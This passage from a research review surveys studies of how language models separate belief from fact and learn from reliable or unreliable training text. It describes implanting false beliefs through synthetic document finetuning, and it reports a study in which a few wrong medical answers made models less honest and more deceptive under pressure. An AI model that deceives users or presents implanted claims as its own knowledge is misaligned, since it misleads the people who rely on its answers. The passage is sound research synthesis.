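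To test the router, they copied activations from a sentence about someone's belief about a different object of a different colour. Every time, the model switched from giving the real colour of Anna's cup to giving the colour she believed it was. If the activations had carried a colour, the model would have given the other object's colour. Removing the belief router from OLMo 2 7B cut its accuracy on belief questions from 96% to zero, and removing the reality router cut its accuracy on reality questions from 100% to 2%.

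This is strong evidence that a model can keep a character's belief separate from the facts within a passage, much as Joshi and colleagues' arithmetic networks held two answers but gave only one. But "reality" in these experiments is whatever the prompt states, so they don't test what happens when a belief conflicts with something the model learned in pretraining.

### When the user holds the false belief

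Suzgun, Gur and colleagues (2024), in *Belief in the Machine*, introduced KaBLE, a test of that conflict made up of 13,000 questions about belief, knowledge and fact. In one task, the user writes "I believe that", followed by a claim, and then asks "Do I believe that?" about the same claim. The correct answer is always yes, whether or not the claim is true.

The journal version, *Language models cannot reliably distinguish belief from knowledge and fact* (2025), covers 24 models. GPT-4o's accuracy fell from 98.2% when the user's belief was true to 64.4% when it was false. DeepSeek R1, which writes out its reasoning before answering, fell from over 90% to 14.4%. The newer models were 95% accurate on other people's false beliefs, compared with 62.6% on the user's. According to Nature Asia's press release of the same title (2025), the drop in accuracy for other people's false beliefs was 1.6%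 in newer models and 15.5% in older ones.

In Stanford's *Why AI still struggles to tell fact from belief* (2025), James Zou, one of the researchers, says that if he tells ChatGPT he believes people use only 10% of their brains, then asks what fraction he believes they use, it explains that the idea is a myth. Zou sees this as a sign that models lack a complete or consistent picture of the user.

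A simpler explanation is that the model answers a different question from the one asked. *Whether LLMs Can Navigate Beliefs and Facts Depends on How You Phrase It* (Nguyen and Salim, 2026) tested ten newer open models from the Qwen 3.5, Gemma 3 and Llama 3 families, varying the verb and adding instructions about checking the claim. The table shows the percentage of cases in which the models correctly confirmed that someone held a false belief.

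| How the user states the belief | No instruction | Must check the facts | Must not check |
|---|---|---|---|
| "believe", "think", "suppose", "am certain" | 48.3 | 37.2 | 80.7 |
| "vaguely remember" | 33.4 | 25.0 | 62.0 |
| "am 80% confident" | 57.0 | 36.0 | 81.5 |
| "seriously doubt" | 69.1 | 61.2 | 80.6 |

A one-sentence instruction corrected many of the errors, so the models could usually tell what the user believed. Their written reasoning also supports this conclusion. When the models checked the claim in their reasoning, they confirmed only 25.1% of false beliefs, compared with 75.8% when they didn't. Nguyen and Salim call this task confusion. Task confusion doesn't explain every error, since even with the instruction the models failed to confirm about a fifth of the false beliefs stated with ordinary verbs such as "believe".

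All ten models were post-trained, which could easily have taught them to correct misinformed users. Testing the base versions would help show how much of the problem comes from pretraining. The contrast with the wine stories suggests that models have no single bias about belief. They tend to assume a mistake after "David thinks", even when he knows the facts, whereas a user who says "I believe" tends to get an answer based on the facts even when the user is mistaken.

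### Surface cues and stronger models

Critics object that models may pass false-belief tests by recognising the format, without working out what the character saw. Studies by Tomer Ullman and by Natalie Shapira and colleagues found that small changes to a story could make models fail questions they had previously answered correctly. *Reasoning Promotes Robustness in Theory of Mind Tasks* (2026) reports that reasoning models sometimes identify a story as "a classic example of a false belief test".

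Steele and colleagues show that a shortcut can greatly raise a model's score on questions about belief. They asked a 3B model what one character thinks another believes. It scored 94% when the text mentioned only one colour, which it could copy, but 28% when the text mentioned two. They therefore used two colours in their main tests and randomised the order of events. On a simple test of this kind, where a character sees one person paint a cup but misses another repainting it, three 3B models failed and three 7B models succeeded. Changing which painter the character saw changed the 7B Qwen model's answer 99% of the time.

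Memorisation is also unlikely to explain the OLMo results. Kouwenhoven and colleagues searched the training data of OLMo 2 and OLMo 3 and did not find the 192 passages, though they acknowledge that the stories closely follow a famous format. They also argue that the effect of "thinks" doesn't rule out real belief reasoning, since people show it too. This argument is a fair reply to the claim that models use only surface cues, but it is less convincing for the stories about Marta, where the 13B model attributed a false belief to the one person who could not have had it.

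Most of these results come from models far smaller than the strongest current ones. The largest model in Trott and colleagues' main sample had 32 billion parameters, and the largest in Rivière and colleagues' had 13 billion, because outsiders can't inspect the training text or activations of closed models. GPT-4o and Gemini 2.5 made no errors on Steele and colleagues' painting test. By October 2026, *Agentic Large Language Models* reported that frontier models match people on many such tests, but that changes in format still disrupt them and that they don't always act on the beliefs they correctly describe.

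*Are LLMs Smarter Than Chimpanzees?* (2026) tested models on stories that require a reader to notice what a character cannot know. Claude 4.5 Opus and Gemini 3 Pro, leading models at the end of 2025, did better than the other models but worse than people. Weaker models often let characters act on information that only the reader had. In one case, DeepSeek R1 made this mistake even after about 2,100 tokens of reasoning. Gemini 3 Pro sometimes made the opposite mistake, finding fault with stories in which no character knew more than they could have.

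## Further training on reliable, unreliable and false documents

A model can keep a character's belief separate from the facts while it processes a story, but that doesn't show what happens in training, when a document permanently changes the model's weights. People discount a rumour from a known liar when they first hear it. Next-token prediction applies the same loss to every document, whoever wrote it, so the network would have to learn to discount unreliable ones.

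### Random tags that mark reliable definitions

Krasheninnikov, Krasheninnikov and colleagues (2024), in *Implicit meta-learning may lead language models to trust more reliable sources*, tested whether a network can learn which sources to trust. They further trained the 2.8-billion-parameter Pythia model on facts about 4,000 famous people, with six questions about each. They replaced most names with random aliases, so that Cleopatra might become "xyz". Some training documents were definitions, which linked an alias to a name, and others were questions about an alias, with answers. Each definition began with a tag, which was a random string of six characters.

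The training had two stages:

1. In the first stage, one tag always came before correct definitions. If the definition linked "xyz" to Cleopatra, the answer to a question about what xyz did was "Queen". Another tag always came before wrong definitions, so a definition might link "abc" to Socrates while the answers about abc fitted somebody else.
2. In the second stage, the model trained only on definitions of new aliases for new people. Without any questions, only the tags gave a hint about which definitions to rely on.

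The second-stage definitions were all correct, so any difference in the model's later answers had to come from the tags. The model did better on questions about the new aliases when the reliable tag had introduced them. The difference was small but statistically clear over 20 runs, each with new tags and aliases. When the researchers asked directly for the name behind an alias, accuracy was lower but the gap between the tags was wider.

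Krasheninnikov and colleagues call this implicit meta-learning, because ordinary training changed how the model learned from later text. Judging by the loss, the model learned to predict definitions with either tag almost equally well, but it used the content of one kind more than the other when answering other questions.

The effect first became noticeable at 1 billion parameters and grew with model size. This makes sense, because a model that hasn't learned where Socrates lived can't detect that a definition conflicts with the answers.

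The researchers also varied how reliable the tags were in the first stage. When each tag came before correct definitions half the time, the model ignored the tags and absorbed the definitions that agreed with the answers in its training text. When the tags were 95% reliable, the model absorbed wrong definitions with the good tag more than correct definitions with the bad one, even though the answers contradicted the wrong definitions and supported the correct ones.

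The model learned some of the wrong definitions even though their tag was perfectly unreliable and learning them tended to worsen its answers in training. This showed after the first stage, when it answered questions about wrongly defined aliases slightly worse than questions about aliases with no definition. Krasheninnikov and colleagues suspect that the model simply came to associate each alias with the name next to it.

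In the second stage, some definitions carried a tag the model had never seen. When asked for the names behind these aliases, the model did better than it did with the reliable tag. If it had learned to trust the reliable tag, it should have done worse with the new one, and this result remains unexplained. When the researchers merged the two stages into one, the model did do better with the reliable tag. The main experiment therefore gives good evidence that a model can treat two sources differently, but weaker evidence that it trusts the more reliable one.

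The model probably doesn't recall the tag when it answers, since a probe could not tell from the activations which tag had introduced an alias. The difference may arise during training. Each training example pushes the weights in some direction, called its gradient, and Krasheninnikov and colleagues found that gradients from reliably tagged definitions were more similar to those from the matching questions. A training step on such a definition should therefore also improve the answers to those questions. The researchers don't know why these gradients are more similar. The effect also depended on word order. For questions that asked for the name behind an alias, the effect appeared only when the name came last in the definition. For the other questions, a weaker effect also appeared when the alias came first, the name second and the tag last.

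"Reliable" here means that a source agrees with other text in the training data. A source that repeats a popular myth could count as reliable if enough other documents repeat it, and Krasheninnikov and colleagues mention conspiracy theories as one way models might go wrong.

### Formal text and correct spelling

Unlike random tags, newspaper articles and forum posts already appear by the millions in pretraining data. In *Formality is Favored*, Li, Cao and colleagues (2024) tested whether a pretrained model learns more from some kinds of text than from others. They invented 1,000 people and gave each two conflicting sets of facts: date and place of birth, university, subject studied and employer. Five documents in one style stated the first set, and five in another style stated the second. After training Llama 2 7B on all the documents, they counted how often it gave the higher probability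 to each style's version. A score of 50% means no preference.

| First style | Second style | Preference for the first |
|---|---|---|
| Newspaper | Novel | 63.9% |
| Scientific report | Novel | 61.8% |
| Newspaper | Social media | 60.7% |
| Correct spelling | Poor spelling | 59.5% |
| Scientific report | Social media | 59.1% |
| Newspaper | Scientific report | 50.3% |
| Social media | Novel | 50.2% |

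When documents conflicted, the model slightly favored formal styles. It also learned faster from them when there was no conflict. Among Pythia models, the preference for newspapers over social media grew with model size and reached 77.3% in the version with 6.9 billion parameters. Two Chinese models tested on Chinese text scored 57% and 60%.

To check whether the model had done better on newspaper text simply because the test sentences resembled it, Li and colleagues rewrote the test in the style of a novel. The average preference for newspapers over novels hardly changed, at 64.8%, but the preference fell from 80.1% to 57.0% for birth dates and rose from 63.7% to 83.5% for subjects studied. The wording of a test evidently matters a good deal for individual facts, so the exact size of the preference means little.

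Li and colleagues propose that models favour text with features that usually accompany agreement with the rest of the corpus. If newspaper-style text usually agrees with other documents, for example, a model would learn to give it more weight. To test this, they attributed conflicting facts about people to two groups of invented newspapers. For some people, additional documents in a neutral style supported one group more often than the other. For the remaining people, each side had only one document. On these remaining people, the model favoured the group that the additional documents had supported more often, and had almost no preference when they had supported both groups equally.

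So style is a cue to whether documents agree, and it is a cue to truth only to the extent that agreement is. On most subjects it is probably a fairly good one, since newspapers are right about birthplaces more often than novels are. It fails when a company's false press release is better spelled than the patients' accounts that contradict it, or when respectable publications share a mistake. The experiment can't measure how well style predicts truth, because the people in it are invented and neither version of their lives is true.

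### Source labels in pretraining

A web page's address is a more direct cue to its source, but standard pretraining leaves it out. In *Physics of Language Models*, Allen-Zhu and Li (2024) studied how such a label might affect learning, using biographies of invented people. One-eighth of the training text covered a limited group, and each fact about them appeared 100 times. The rest was "junk", drawn from biographies of 100 million other people, most of whom appeared once or not at all.

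The junk cut the amount of useful knowledge that the models stored by a factor of up to 20. When Allen-Zhu and Li put a special token at the start of every useful biography, without telling the models what it meant, the amount fell only by a factor of two. When each useful fact appeared 300 times, models trained with the junk and the token stored as much useful knowledge as models that saw each fact 100 times without junk.

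The junk was not false, but its facts appeared too rarely for the model to learn. When the researchers replaced it with facts about only 1,000 people, repeated many times, the new text did no harm. The token therefore marked text worth memorising, which is not the same as true text, although an encyclopedia may be both.

In *Metadata Conditioning Accelerates Language Model Pre-training*, Gao, Wettig and colleagues (2025) began each document with the name of the website it came from for the first 90% of training. They left the names out for the last 10% so that the model would also work without them. A model with 1.6 billion parameters, trained this way on 160 billion tokens, averaged 56.7% on ten benchmarks, compared with 55.7% for a model trained without the names. Without the names, a model needed 240 billion tokens to reach 56.7%.

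TruthfulQA was one of the ten benchmarks. Training with addresses raised the score from 35.2% to 38.5%, but the ordinary model trained on more data reached 37.8%, and each figure comes from a single training run. These results are little evidence that source labels improve truthfulness in particular.

The labels did let users choose a source. Gao and colleagues put a website's address before each question, without any sample answers. They used 4chan, a message board known for offensive posts, and Fact Monster, a trivia site.

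| Address before the question | Harder science questions (ARC-Challenge) | Common sense (CommonsenseQA) | Elementary science (OpenBookQA) |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 43.2% | 54.7% | 48.4% |
| 4chan | 41.1% | 53.6% | 47.8% |
| Fact Monster | 45.7% | 60.9% | 52.4% |

The model had the same knowledge in all three conditions, so part of its score depended on whose answer it was predicting. Andreas reached the same conclusion from the prompt about Professor Smith.

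The meaning of the addresses made no difference to the benefit in training. When Gao and colleagues replaced each address with a random string, the average was still 56.7%. Endings such as "org", which group many sites together, worked less well (56.2%). The labels seem to help by showing which documents belong together. Gao and colleagues leave open whether a model then learns to prioritise the useful groups or just organises the corpus better without ranking them.

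Later work found that labels have limits. According to *Beyond URLs* (2025), only fine-grained labels speed up training, and combining web addresses with detailed quality scores gives no additional benefit. *When Does Metadata Conditioning (NOT) Work for Language Model Pre-Training?* (2025) used artificial text with known hidden properties and found that labels can make a model worse at inferring those properties from a short passage. Presumably, when a label usually supplies the answer, training does less to teach the model to infer it from the text.

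### Who says it and whether it is so

In the earlier example of a reliable and an unreliable source, the best forecast without a label is an 88.5% chance that a document's first answer is correct. With a label, the forecast is 95% for the reliable source and 30% for the unreliable one. If we count each answer only as right or wrong, the label lowers the average loss from 0.36 to 0.24.

Putting the source's name before a document also gives the model another way to fit a false statement. Suppose a folklore site states that a broken mirror brings seven years of bad luck. Training on that page makes those words more probable. If the site's name comes first, training can strengthen the link between that site and the myth without changing the model's predictions for a medical site. Without the name, the change is more likely to affect the model's answers to any question about mirrors.

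The loss doesn't force a network to store the myth this way, and the partly absorbed definitions in Krasheninnikov and colleagues' experiment suggest that it may do both. Even a network that stores every claim with its source has learned only who says what. It needs other evidence to favour one source's version, and in that experiment the questions provided it. A web address also identifies the publisher rather than the speaker, so a newspaper's report and a lie it quotes have the same address.

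### Implanting a false belief with synthetic documents

Researchers can also remove the disagreement altogether. In synthetic document finetuning, a language model writes thousands of documents that all treat a chosen claim as true, and the researchers train another model on them. Slocum, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *Believe It or Not*, used the method to implant 24 false claims, one at a time, in Llama 3.3 70B, a post-trained model. The claims came in four groups:

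| Group | Example |
|---|---|
| Events after the model's training data ends | Indonesia withdrew its application to join the BRICS group in January 2025 |
| Recent events before that date | The golfer Dustin Johnson rejected a move to the LIV tour in 2022 |
| Subtle technical errors | Roman concrete repairs itself by absorbing methane from the air |
| Egregious errors | Gravity follows an inverse cube law |

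For each claim, the researchers started with a several-paragraph description of a world in which it is true. They then used a model to write 40,000 documents set in that world, including news articles, textbook passages and academic papers, about 20 million tokens in total. They mixed these with 40,000 ordinary web pages and trained Llama on the result.

Slocum and colleagues compared this with two other methods. One put a persuasive case for the claim in the model's instructions. The other, AlphaEdit, changed the weights directly to replace one fact with another. They used three kinds of test to find out how deep the resulting beliefs went, and these overlap with Herrmann and Levinstein's criteria for belief.

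The researchers first tested whether models used the false claims in related reasoning. One claim was that cakes bake at 450°F, when the usual temperature is 350°F. They asked models to write software for a smart oven, or to estimate a bakery's maintenance budget, which depends on how fast its ovens wear out. Models trained on the documents mostly used the false claim in such tasks, as did models given it in their instructions, but models edited with AlphaEdit mostly did not.

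The two successful methods differed in how well the claim survived challenge. The researchers told each model that it had just been trained on something false and should answer from common sense. They also had a second model argue against the claim for four turns. Models given the claim in their instructions often abandoned it, while models trained on documents mostly kept it, and some of these tried to persuade the other model. Letting Qwen3-32B reason for longer, up to about 1,200 tokens, also made little difference. The researchers then told a model that had not been trained on the documents to pretend the claim was true. It answered direct questions as if it were true but did badly when also told to scrutinise its reasoning, so the document-trained models were not just pretending in this way.

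The third test compared how the models internally represent implanted claims and real knowledge. A standard truth probe classified most of the implanted claims as true and the correct versions as false. It did the same for claims that appeared only in the instructions, even though the models abandoned those claims under pressure. A standard probe's classification of a claim as true is therefore poor evidence that a model has a lasting belief in it, as the earlier experiments on context also suggested.

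Slocum and colleagues then made the probe's task easier, so that false claims would be harder to mistake for true ones. They implanted 20 false and 20 true claims in Llama 3.1 8B, included 20 facts they had not implanted, and trained each probe to separate true from false on 59 of the 60 subjects before testing it on the remaining one. The probes identified most of the false claims, except for all the events after the end of the training data and three of the five recent events before it. But a probe can identify a claim as false without the model disbelieving it. The synthetic documents contained more words expressing surprise than ordinary web text, and Slocum and colleagues suspect that the probes relied on this difference.

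### Which claims resist

Plausibility mattered most. Before training, the researchers used multiple-choice questions to measure the probability the model assigned to each false claim. In most tests, this probability accounted for about 60% of the variation in how well training instilled the claim. Egregious claims also produced inconsistent behaviour. A model trained on the inverse cube law used it to solve physics problems, but correctly identified the law as the error when asked to criticise a text that stated it.

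Training usually instilled plausible claims after 2,000 to 10,000 documents, while egregious claims kept benefiting from more documents, up to 40,000. For one egregious claim, the share of answers to open questions that agreed with it fell from 80% to 50% when the researchers repeated 2,000 documents instead of using 40,000 different ones. Paraphrases of a single description worked about as well as varied documents when models were asked about a claim directly, but much less well when the claim had to be used in related reasoning.

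The apparent authority of the sources hardly mattered. Slocum and colleagues rewrote the documents to cite real institutions, invented ones or none, and the results stayed the same. Replacing technical terms with lay language lowered belief somewhat on certain tests. These findings are hard to reconcile with the studies of tags and styles. One difference is that all these documents agreed, so the model never had to choose between sources. Tens of thousands of documents may also be enough to make a model believe a claim, whatever sources they cite.

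Labeling the synthetic documents also did little to weaken the model's belief in the false claims they contained. Slocum and colleagues put the same marker before every synthetic document and left it off the ordinary web pages. Compared with models trained without the marker, the model brought up the implanted subject less often in unrelated answers and could rarely name it when asked what it had recently trained on. It had learned when to mention the claim, but it still treated the claim as true outside marked text.

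Sutradhar and Roger (2026), in *Can you make models believe false facts in the prompt?*, show that the outcome can depend on the learning rate, which sets how far each training step changes the weights. They wanted a single model that would accept any false fact placed in a tag in its instructions, so they trained Qwen3-8B on documents about many false facts, with each document's fact in a tag before it. At a low learning rate, the model accepted the facts only when the tag was there. At two and four times that rate, it began to accept them without the tag.

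The model also learned to accept facts it had not trained on. Sutradhar and Roger measured how often it acted on a new false fact in its instructions without citing them as the source. On simple questions, the rate rose from 9% in the original model to 65% after training on 100 facts and 86% after 10,000. The original rate was low partly because that model almost always said where it had got the fact when it went along with one. Training taught the model to present claims from its instructions as its own knowledge. When users pushed back, the new beliefs were weaker than those from training on a single fact, and the model was less likely to adopt egregious ones.

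### Effects on neighbouring beliefs

Implanting a falsehood in a model can also change its other beliefs. *What Happens When You Train Models on False Facts?* used truth probes to measure this effect in Llama 3 models with 3 and 8 billion parameters. It implanted three of the egregious claims: wrong instructions for baking cakes, the discovery of a new dwarf planet in 2024, and mathematical results that depend on location. For each claim, it tested 20 statements that would be more likely if the claim were true, such as that schools have updated their science curricula, along with their negations. The table shows the average change in the probability that the probe assigned to these statements being true.

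| Falsehood | Model | The claim itself | Related statements | Their negations |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cakes | 3B | +0.53 | +0.27 | −0.06 |
| Cakes | 8B | +0.38 | −0.02 | −0.05 |
| Dwarf planet | 3B | +0.05 | +0.05 | 0 |
| Dwarf planet | 8B | +0.09 | −0.06 | −0.03 |
| Mathematics | 3B | +0.21 | +0.10 | −0.22 |
| Mathematics | 8B | +0.54 | +0.16 | −0.26 |

Related beliefs moved in the expected direction in the smaller model, but in the larger one the shift was clear only for mathematics. The smaller model's scores also changed on unrelated statements, such as one about how long sloths can hold their breath, so some of what looked like reasoning from the falsehood may have been a general disturbance of its scores.

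The study also reports that training on falsehoods made true and false statements harder to tell apart. In the 8B model, the average gap between their scores fell from 0.88 to between 0.67 and 0.78, almost entirely because true statements scored lower. Training on travel bookings or helpful conversations left the gap unchanged, but training on ordinary mathematics problems reduced it to 0.75, about as much as the falsehoods did. Unfamiliar material may therefore be enough to produce the effect, even if it isn't false.

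Sutradhar and Roger found related damage to models' ability to tell real things from invented ones, which they measured by comparing the probabilities a model gave to each being real. Models trained on documents about a single false fact lost much of this ability. The model trained on thousands of facts, each with its own tag, kept most of it, plausibly because it could associate each falsehood with its tag, while a model without tags had to fit the falsehood into its general picture of the world.

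### Small amounts of bad advice

While the synthetic documents change what a model takes to be true, other training data can change whether it reports this truthfully. Hu, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs Deceive Unintentionally*, mixed wrong medical answers into an ordinary dataset for teaching models to follow instructions. They measured honesty with MASK, a benchmark that compares a model's answer to a neutral question with its answer under pressure, for example when it has to sell a product it has just described as harmful.

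With 1% bad samples in the training data, Qwen2.5-7B's honesty score fell by 25% relative to the original model and by over 30% relative to a version trained only on the ordinary data. Llama 3.1 8B's score fell by 8% relative to the original model with 1% bad samples, and by 10% with 2%.

Results on a second benchmark were less consistent. In Qwen, the deception rate rose from 18.9% with no bad samples to 22.8% with 2% and 26.3% with 20%. In Llama, it was 25.7% with none, 21.1% with 5%, 30.6% with 30% and 26.7% with 50%. Small shares of bad samples can do harm, but how much depends on the model and the test. The effect is better described as emergent misalignment. Belief in the bad advice need not be the cause, since the tests cover sales talk and other subjects unrelated to medicine.

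### How far finetuning can stand in for pretraining

These experiments show that text alone can give a model a false belief that it uses in reasoning and defends in argument. Pretraining makes the same kind of weight changes, so next-token prediction does not itself protect a model from learning a falsehood this way. It is much harder to infer from these experiments how often this happens in pretraining.

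One problem is that twenty million tokens about cake temperatures are concentrated at the end of training instead of scattered among trillions of tokens on other subjects. Slocum and colleagues found that models trained only on the synthetic documents tended to bring up the implanted claim where it didn't belong. The models named it about equally often whether the researchers asked for something true or something false from their recent training, so its prominence had little to do with its apparent truth. Adding web pages reduced this but did not eliminate it.

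Finetuning also starts from a different point than pretraining, with a model that has already learned when cakes come out burnt and what a newspaper looks like. Its resistance to the inverse cube law comes from physics it learned earlier, and its preference for formal text comes from registers in its earlier training data. A network at the start of pretraining has learned neither the physics nor the registers, and has to learn what is true and who is reliable from the same documents. Krasheninnikov and colleagues reproduced their effect in a small network trained from scratch, but the effect was weak and the network was trained on a toy task about numbers.

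The greatest difference between the synthetic documents and real web text is that nothing in the synthetic documents contradicts the false claims. Sutradhar and Roger's procedure removed hedging and any allusion to the true version, whereas people on the web debunk real myths, joke about them or quote them in order to disagree. The experiments with tags and styles do include conflicting text, which makes them better models of a mixed corpus. But their conflicts concern random aliases and invented people, so the model had nothing to unlearn.

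## Changing the mix of text in pretraining

Researchers train models from scratch on corpora with more of a kind of text, or without it, to find out what it contributes from the beginning of training. This takes a lot of computing. Myntti and colleagues used nearly 11,000 hours of GPU time to train each of their models, which had only 1.71 billion parameters. Most of these studies therefore use small models and train each one only once or twice, so small differences between models may be due to chance.

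### Training on one register at a time

Myntti and colleagues trained twelve models, each on one kind of text from an English web corpus, and a thirteenth on the corpus's natural mix. They trained each model on about 100 billion tokens, repeating documents when the corpus had too little text of the kind they needed. The table shows average accuracy on nine benchmarks.

| Training text | Tokens available (billions) | Average accuracy |
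|---|---|---|
| Pages that both instruct and inform | 70 | 46.5% |
| Natural mix | – | 45.7% |
| Descriptions of a thing or person | 781 | 45.2% |
| Opinion, including reviews and sermons | 416 | 44.7% |
| Instructions and recipes | 100 | 44.7% |
| Narrative, including news and blogs | 545 | 44.1% |
| Wikis and information sites | 695 | 43.7% |
| Discussion forums | 314 | 43.1% |
| Interviews and speeches | 32 | 42.2% |
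| News alone | 404 | 41.8% |
| Advertising and commercial sites | 421 | 39.3% |
| Machine translation | 306 | 37.4% |
| Lyrics and poems | 20 | 35.8% |

Blends of the stronger registers did better than the natural mix. Equal parts of instructive-informational pages, instructions and descriptions gave 46.6%, and adding opinion raised this to 47.5%. Then adding narrative lowered it to 47.2%, and adding forum posts lowered it further to 46.4%. The total amount of text stayed the same, so forum posts may have done harm or just displaced more useful text.

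The model trained on news did poorly, even though pretrained models tend to favour newspaper style when documents conflict. These findings are compatible, because a model can give more weight to newspapers in such conflicts and still learn less from training on news alone. The registers also had different strengths. Narrative helped with questions about social situations and with working out whom a pronoun refers to, but the narrative model barely beat guessing on hard science questions. Instructions helped with physical tasks but did little for world knowledge. Opinion was among the best for common sense and social questions, perhaps because reviewers and preachers explain their reasons.

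All nine benchmarks measure knowledge and reasoning. None tests whether a model represents truth or tracks who believes what. A model trained on forums might be good at predicting what a flat-Earther will say next, but its score of 43.1% would not reflect that.

### What novels add

In *Generative AI & Fictionality*, Roland and So (2026) trained two versions of BERT on 2 billion words each, one only on Wikipedia and the other on Wikipedia with a quarter of the text replaced by novels.

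On new Wikipedia articles, the Wikipedia version correctly guessed 65% of hidden words and the version with novels 63%. On new novels, the scores were 54% and 66%. The novels also improved predictions of about two dozen words in Wikipedia articles, including "you", "she", "know", "want", "could", "would" and "nothing". These are words for people, their states of mind and things that might have been otherwise.

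When Roland and So had the models generate sentences, the Wikipedia version wrote about elections, birds' nests and pop charts. About half the sentences from the fiction version contained dialogue, and another quarter described what characters thought or did. The researchers also looked for the passages in new novels that training on fiction had made most predictable, taking one from each of 50 authors. Every passage had more than one character. In one, a woman infers from a man's clenched jaw that he wants to argue.

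Novels supply a lot of text in which the next word depends on what somebody perceives or wants. This doesn't show that BERT learned to track beliefs, since a model could learn that "want" is common in dialogue without tracking who wants what. A better test would be to run the versions trained with and without novels on the false-belief stories about the wine, although models this small might fail either way.

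### What quality filters keep

Developers usually select pretraining text by quality rather than by register. Mohri, Duchi and Hashimoto (2026), in *A Bitter Lesson for Data Filtering*, applied five standard filters to a sample of Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages, and measured how much text each kept.

| Filter | What it requires | Share of text kept |
|---|---|---|
| Common words | At least two occurrences of words such as "the", "of" and "that" | 50.4% |
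| Repetition | Few duplicated lines, paragraphs or phrases | 45.3% |
| English | A classifier rates the page as English | 28.2% |
| RefinedWeb | All of the above and similar rules | 13% |
| DCLM-Baseline | RefinedWeb, then removal of duplicates and a quality classifier | 2.1% |

A quality classifier typically learns to tell a chosen set of good text, which may be reference works, books or careful explanations, from ordinary web pages. The developer then keeps pages that resemble the good set. Myntti and colleagues note that this set can itself be biased in its language, topics or demographics. Other classifiers score how useful a page would be for teaching.

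None of these filters checks whether a page is true. Nobody seems to have measured how many lies, guesses or quotations they remove, so their effect has to be inferred from their criteria. A filter that favours textbooks and encyclopedias probably removes a lot of forum argument, advertising, gossip and amateur fiction. It should keep an article that quotes a myth to refute it and a physics lesson that begins by supposing that the Earth is flat, but it would also keep well-written falsehoods.

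This could leave a model with fewer errors in its text but also fewer clues about where the errors are. Take the earlier example, in which a reliable source writes 90% of documents and gets 5% of answers wrong, and an unreliable one writes 10% and gets 70% wrong. Suppose a filter removes 80% of the unreliable documents and, by mistake, 20% of the reliable ones. The share of wrong answers falls from 11.5% to

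(0.72 × 0.05 + 0.02 × 0.7) / 0.74 ≈ 6.8%.

Before filtering, 61% of the wrong answers come from the unreliable source. After filtering, 28% do, and the rest come from the reliable source. The model trains on less false text, but it also gains less from learning to recognise the unreliable source, because that source now writes under 3% of the text.

### When unfiltered text wins

Filtering helps when computing power is limited. Myntti and colleagues found that a model trained on FineWeb, a filtered web corpus, scored 46.6%, while one trained on their lightly processed natural mix scored 45.7%. Mohri and colleagues also got their worst results from unfiltered text when they used little computation.

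They then increased the computation by training models of 15 million to 7 billion parameters on samples of Common Crawl and its filtered versions, with as many passes over the data as helped. They measured the loss on three collections of cleaner text. With a sample of 670 million tokens, models of 330 million parameters or more eventually reached a lower loss when trained on the unfiltered text than on any of the five filtered versions. This is presumably partly because filtering left so little text. The strictest filter kept only about 14 million tokens, which a model had to repeat many times.

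Larger samples needed more training before the unfiltered text gave better results. A model with 1 billion parameters needed about one pass over 670 million tokens but about ten passes over 10 billion. Mohri and colleagues extrapolate this trend to 240 trillion tokens of Common Crawl, a corpus 24,000 times larger than any they tested. They predict that unfiltered text would overtake RefinedWeb at about 10³⁰ arithmetic operations, some 2,000 times their estimate for the largest training runs so far.

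Even adding web pages with their words in random order improved the larger models after enough training, possibly because a scrambled sentence about the capital of France still puts "France" near "Paris". Mohri and colleagues explain this tolerance with a simple mathematical model in which a large enough network handles good and bad text through separate components. But the explanation assumes that the network can tell the two apart, which is easy when a page is scrambled and much harder when it is fluent but false.

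Mohri and colleagues make a similar exception. They expect a model to learn the wrong capital if enough documents say that the capital of France is Copenhagen, but they argue that such text is rare. To check this, they searched Common Crawl for pages related to exam questions and had GPT-5 mini classify them. For medical genetics, they found an average of 2.80 documents that supported the correct answer and 0.23 that contradicted it. For world religions, the figures were 5.89 and zero. These results are reassuring about exam questions, but few exam questions have a popular wrong answer. The counts could be very different for questions about broken mirrors or vaccines.

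### Toxic text and the case for keeping bad examples

A filter can also remove examples that a model needs in order to recognise what it should avoid. In *When Bad Data Leads to Good Models*, Li, Chen and colleagues (2025) tested this with toxic language. They trained models with 1 billion parameters on a fixed amount of clean web text, plus posts from the message board 4chan that made up 0% to 25% of the total.

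Their reasoning starts from the fact that a network has more features to represent than it has dimensions, so the directions for different features overlap. They measure how entangled feature *i* is by its largest overlap with any other feature:

entanglement = max |vᵢ · vⱼ|, over all j ≠ i

where each v is a direction of length 1. A value of 0 means that researchers can push the activations along one direction without affecting the others, and a value of 1 means that two features share a line. In a tiny network with 12 features and 4 dimensions, a rare feature was more entangled than the rest, and became less so as it got more common in the training data. If toxicity behaves in the same way, a model trained on very clean text will have a muddled direction for it.

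In the larger models, adding 4chan posts raised the accuracy of toxicity probes by only about one percentage point on average, though probes on more of the model's components became very accurate. It had a much bigger effect on steering. In the table, toxicity is an automatic score from 0 to 100 for the model's continuations of difficult prompts. The loss is measured on ordinary web text, and a higher loss means more damage to the model's general ability.

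| Treatment | Toxicity, clean text only | Toxicity, 10% 4chan | Loss, clean text only | Loss, 10% 4chan |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 41.4 | 49.5 | 2.60 | 2.62 |
| Instruction to be respectful | 32.1 | 29.1 | 2.62 | 2.62 |
| Weak steering | 36.3 | 16.3 | 2.63 | 2.65 |
| Strong steering | 19.8 | 2.6 | 2.88 | 3.23 |
| Finetuning on sample answers | 39.3 | 37.6 | 2.68 | 2.71 |
| Training on preferred answers | 38.9 | 27.5 | 2.71 | 2.73 |

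Weak steering gives the fairest comparison, because it did little damage to either model. It more than halved the toxicity of the model trained with 4chan posts but reduced the other model's toxicity by only an eighth. Strong steering produced the lowest toxicity score of all but did more damage to the model trained with 4chan posts. The benefit of toxic training text for steering began to shrink once that text made up more than 10% of the training data.

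Li and colleagues leave other features to future work, so their results don't show whether training on some false text would give a model a cleaner representation of truth. One of the small networks in the experiments on truth signals offers some support for the idea, since it lost its truth signal when researchers removed every false sequence. There is also good reason to doubt it, because toxicity is mostly visible in the words, whereas a model can't recognise "Riga is in Estonia" as false unless it already knows where Riga is.

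False text can also do harm that toxic text doesn't, because the model may learn a wrong answer in place of the right one. Scattered errors do limited harm of this kind, but a model can learn a coherent false doctrine as readily as the truth. Researchers could test this by repeating Li and colleagues' design with false documents in place of 4chan text, using random errors in some corpora and a consistent false doctrine in others. They would need to measure both how well the truth probes work and how many of the falsehoods the model learned to repeat.

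### Removing knowledge and adding dispositions

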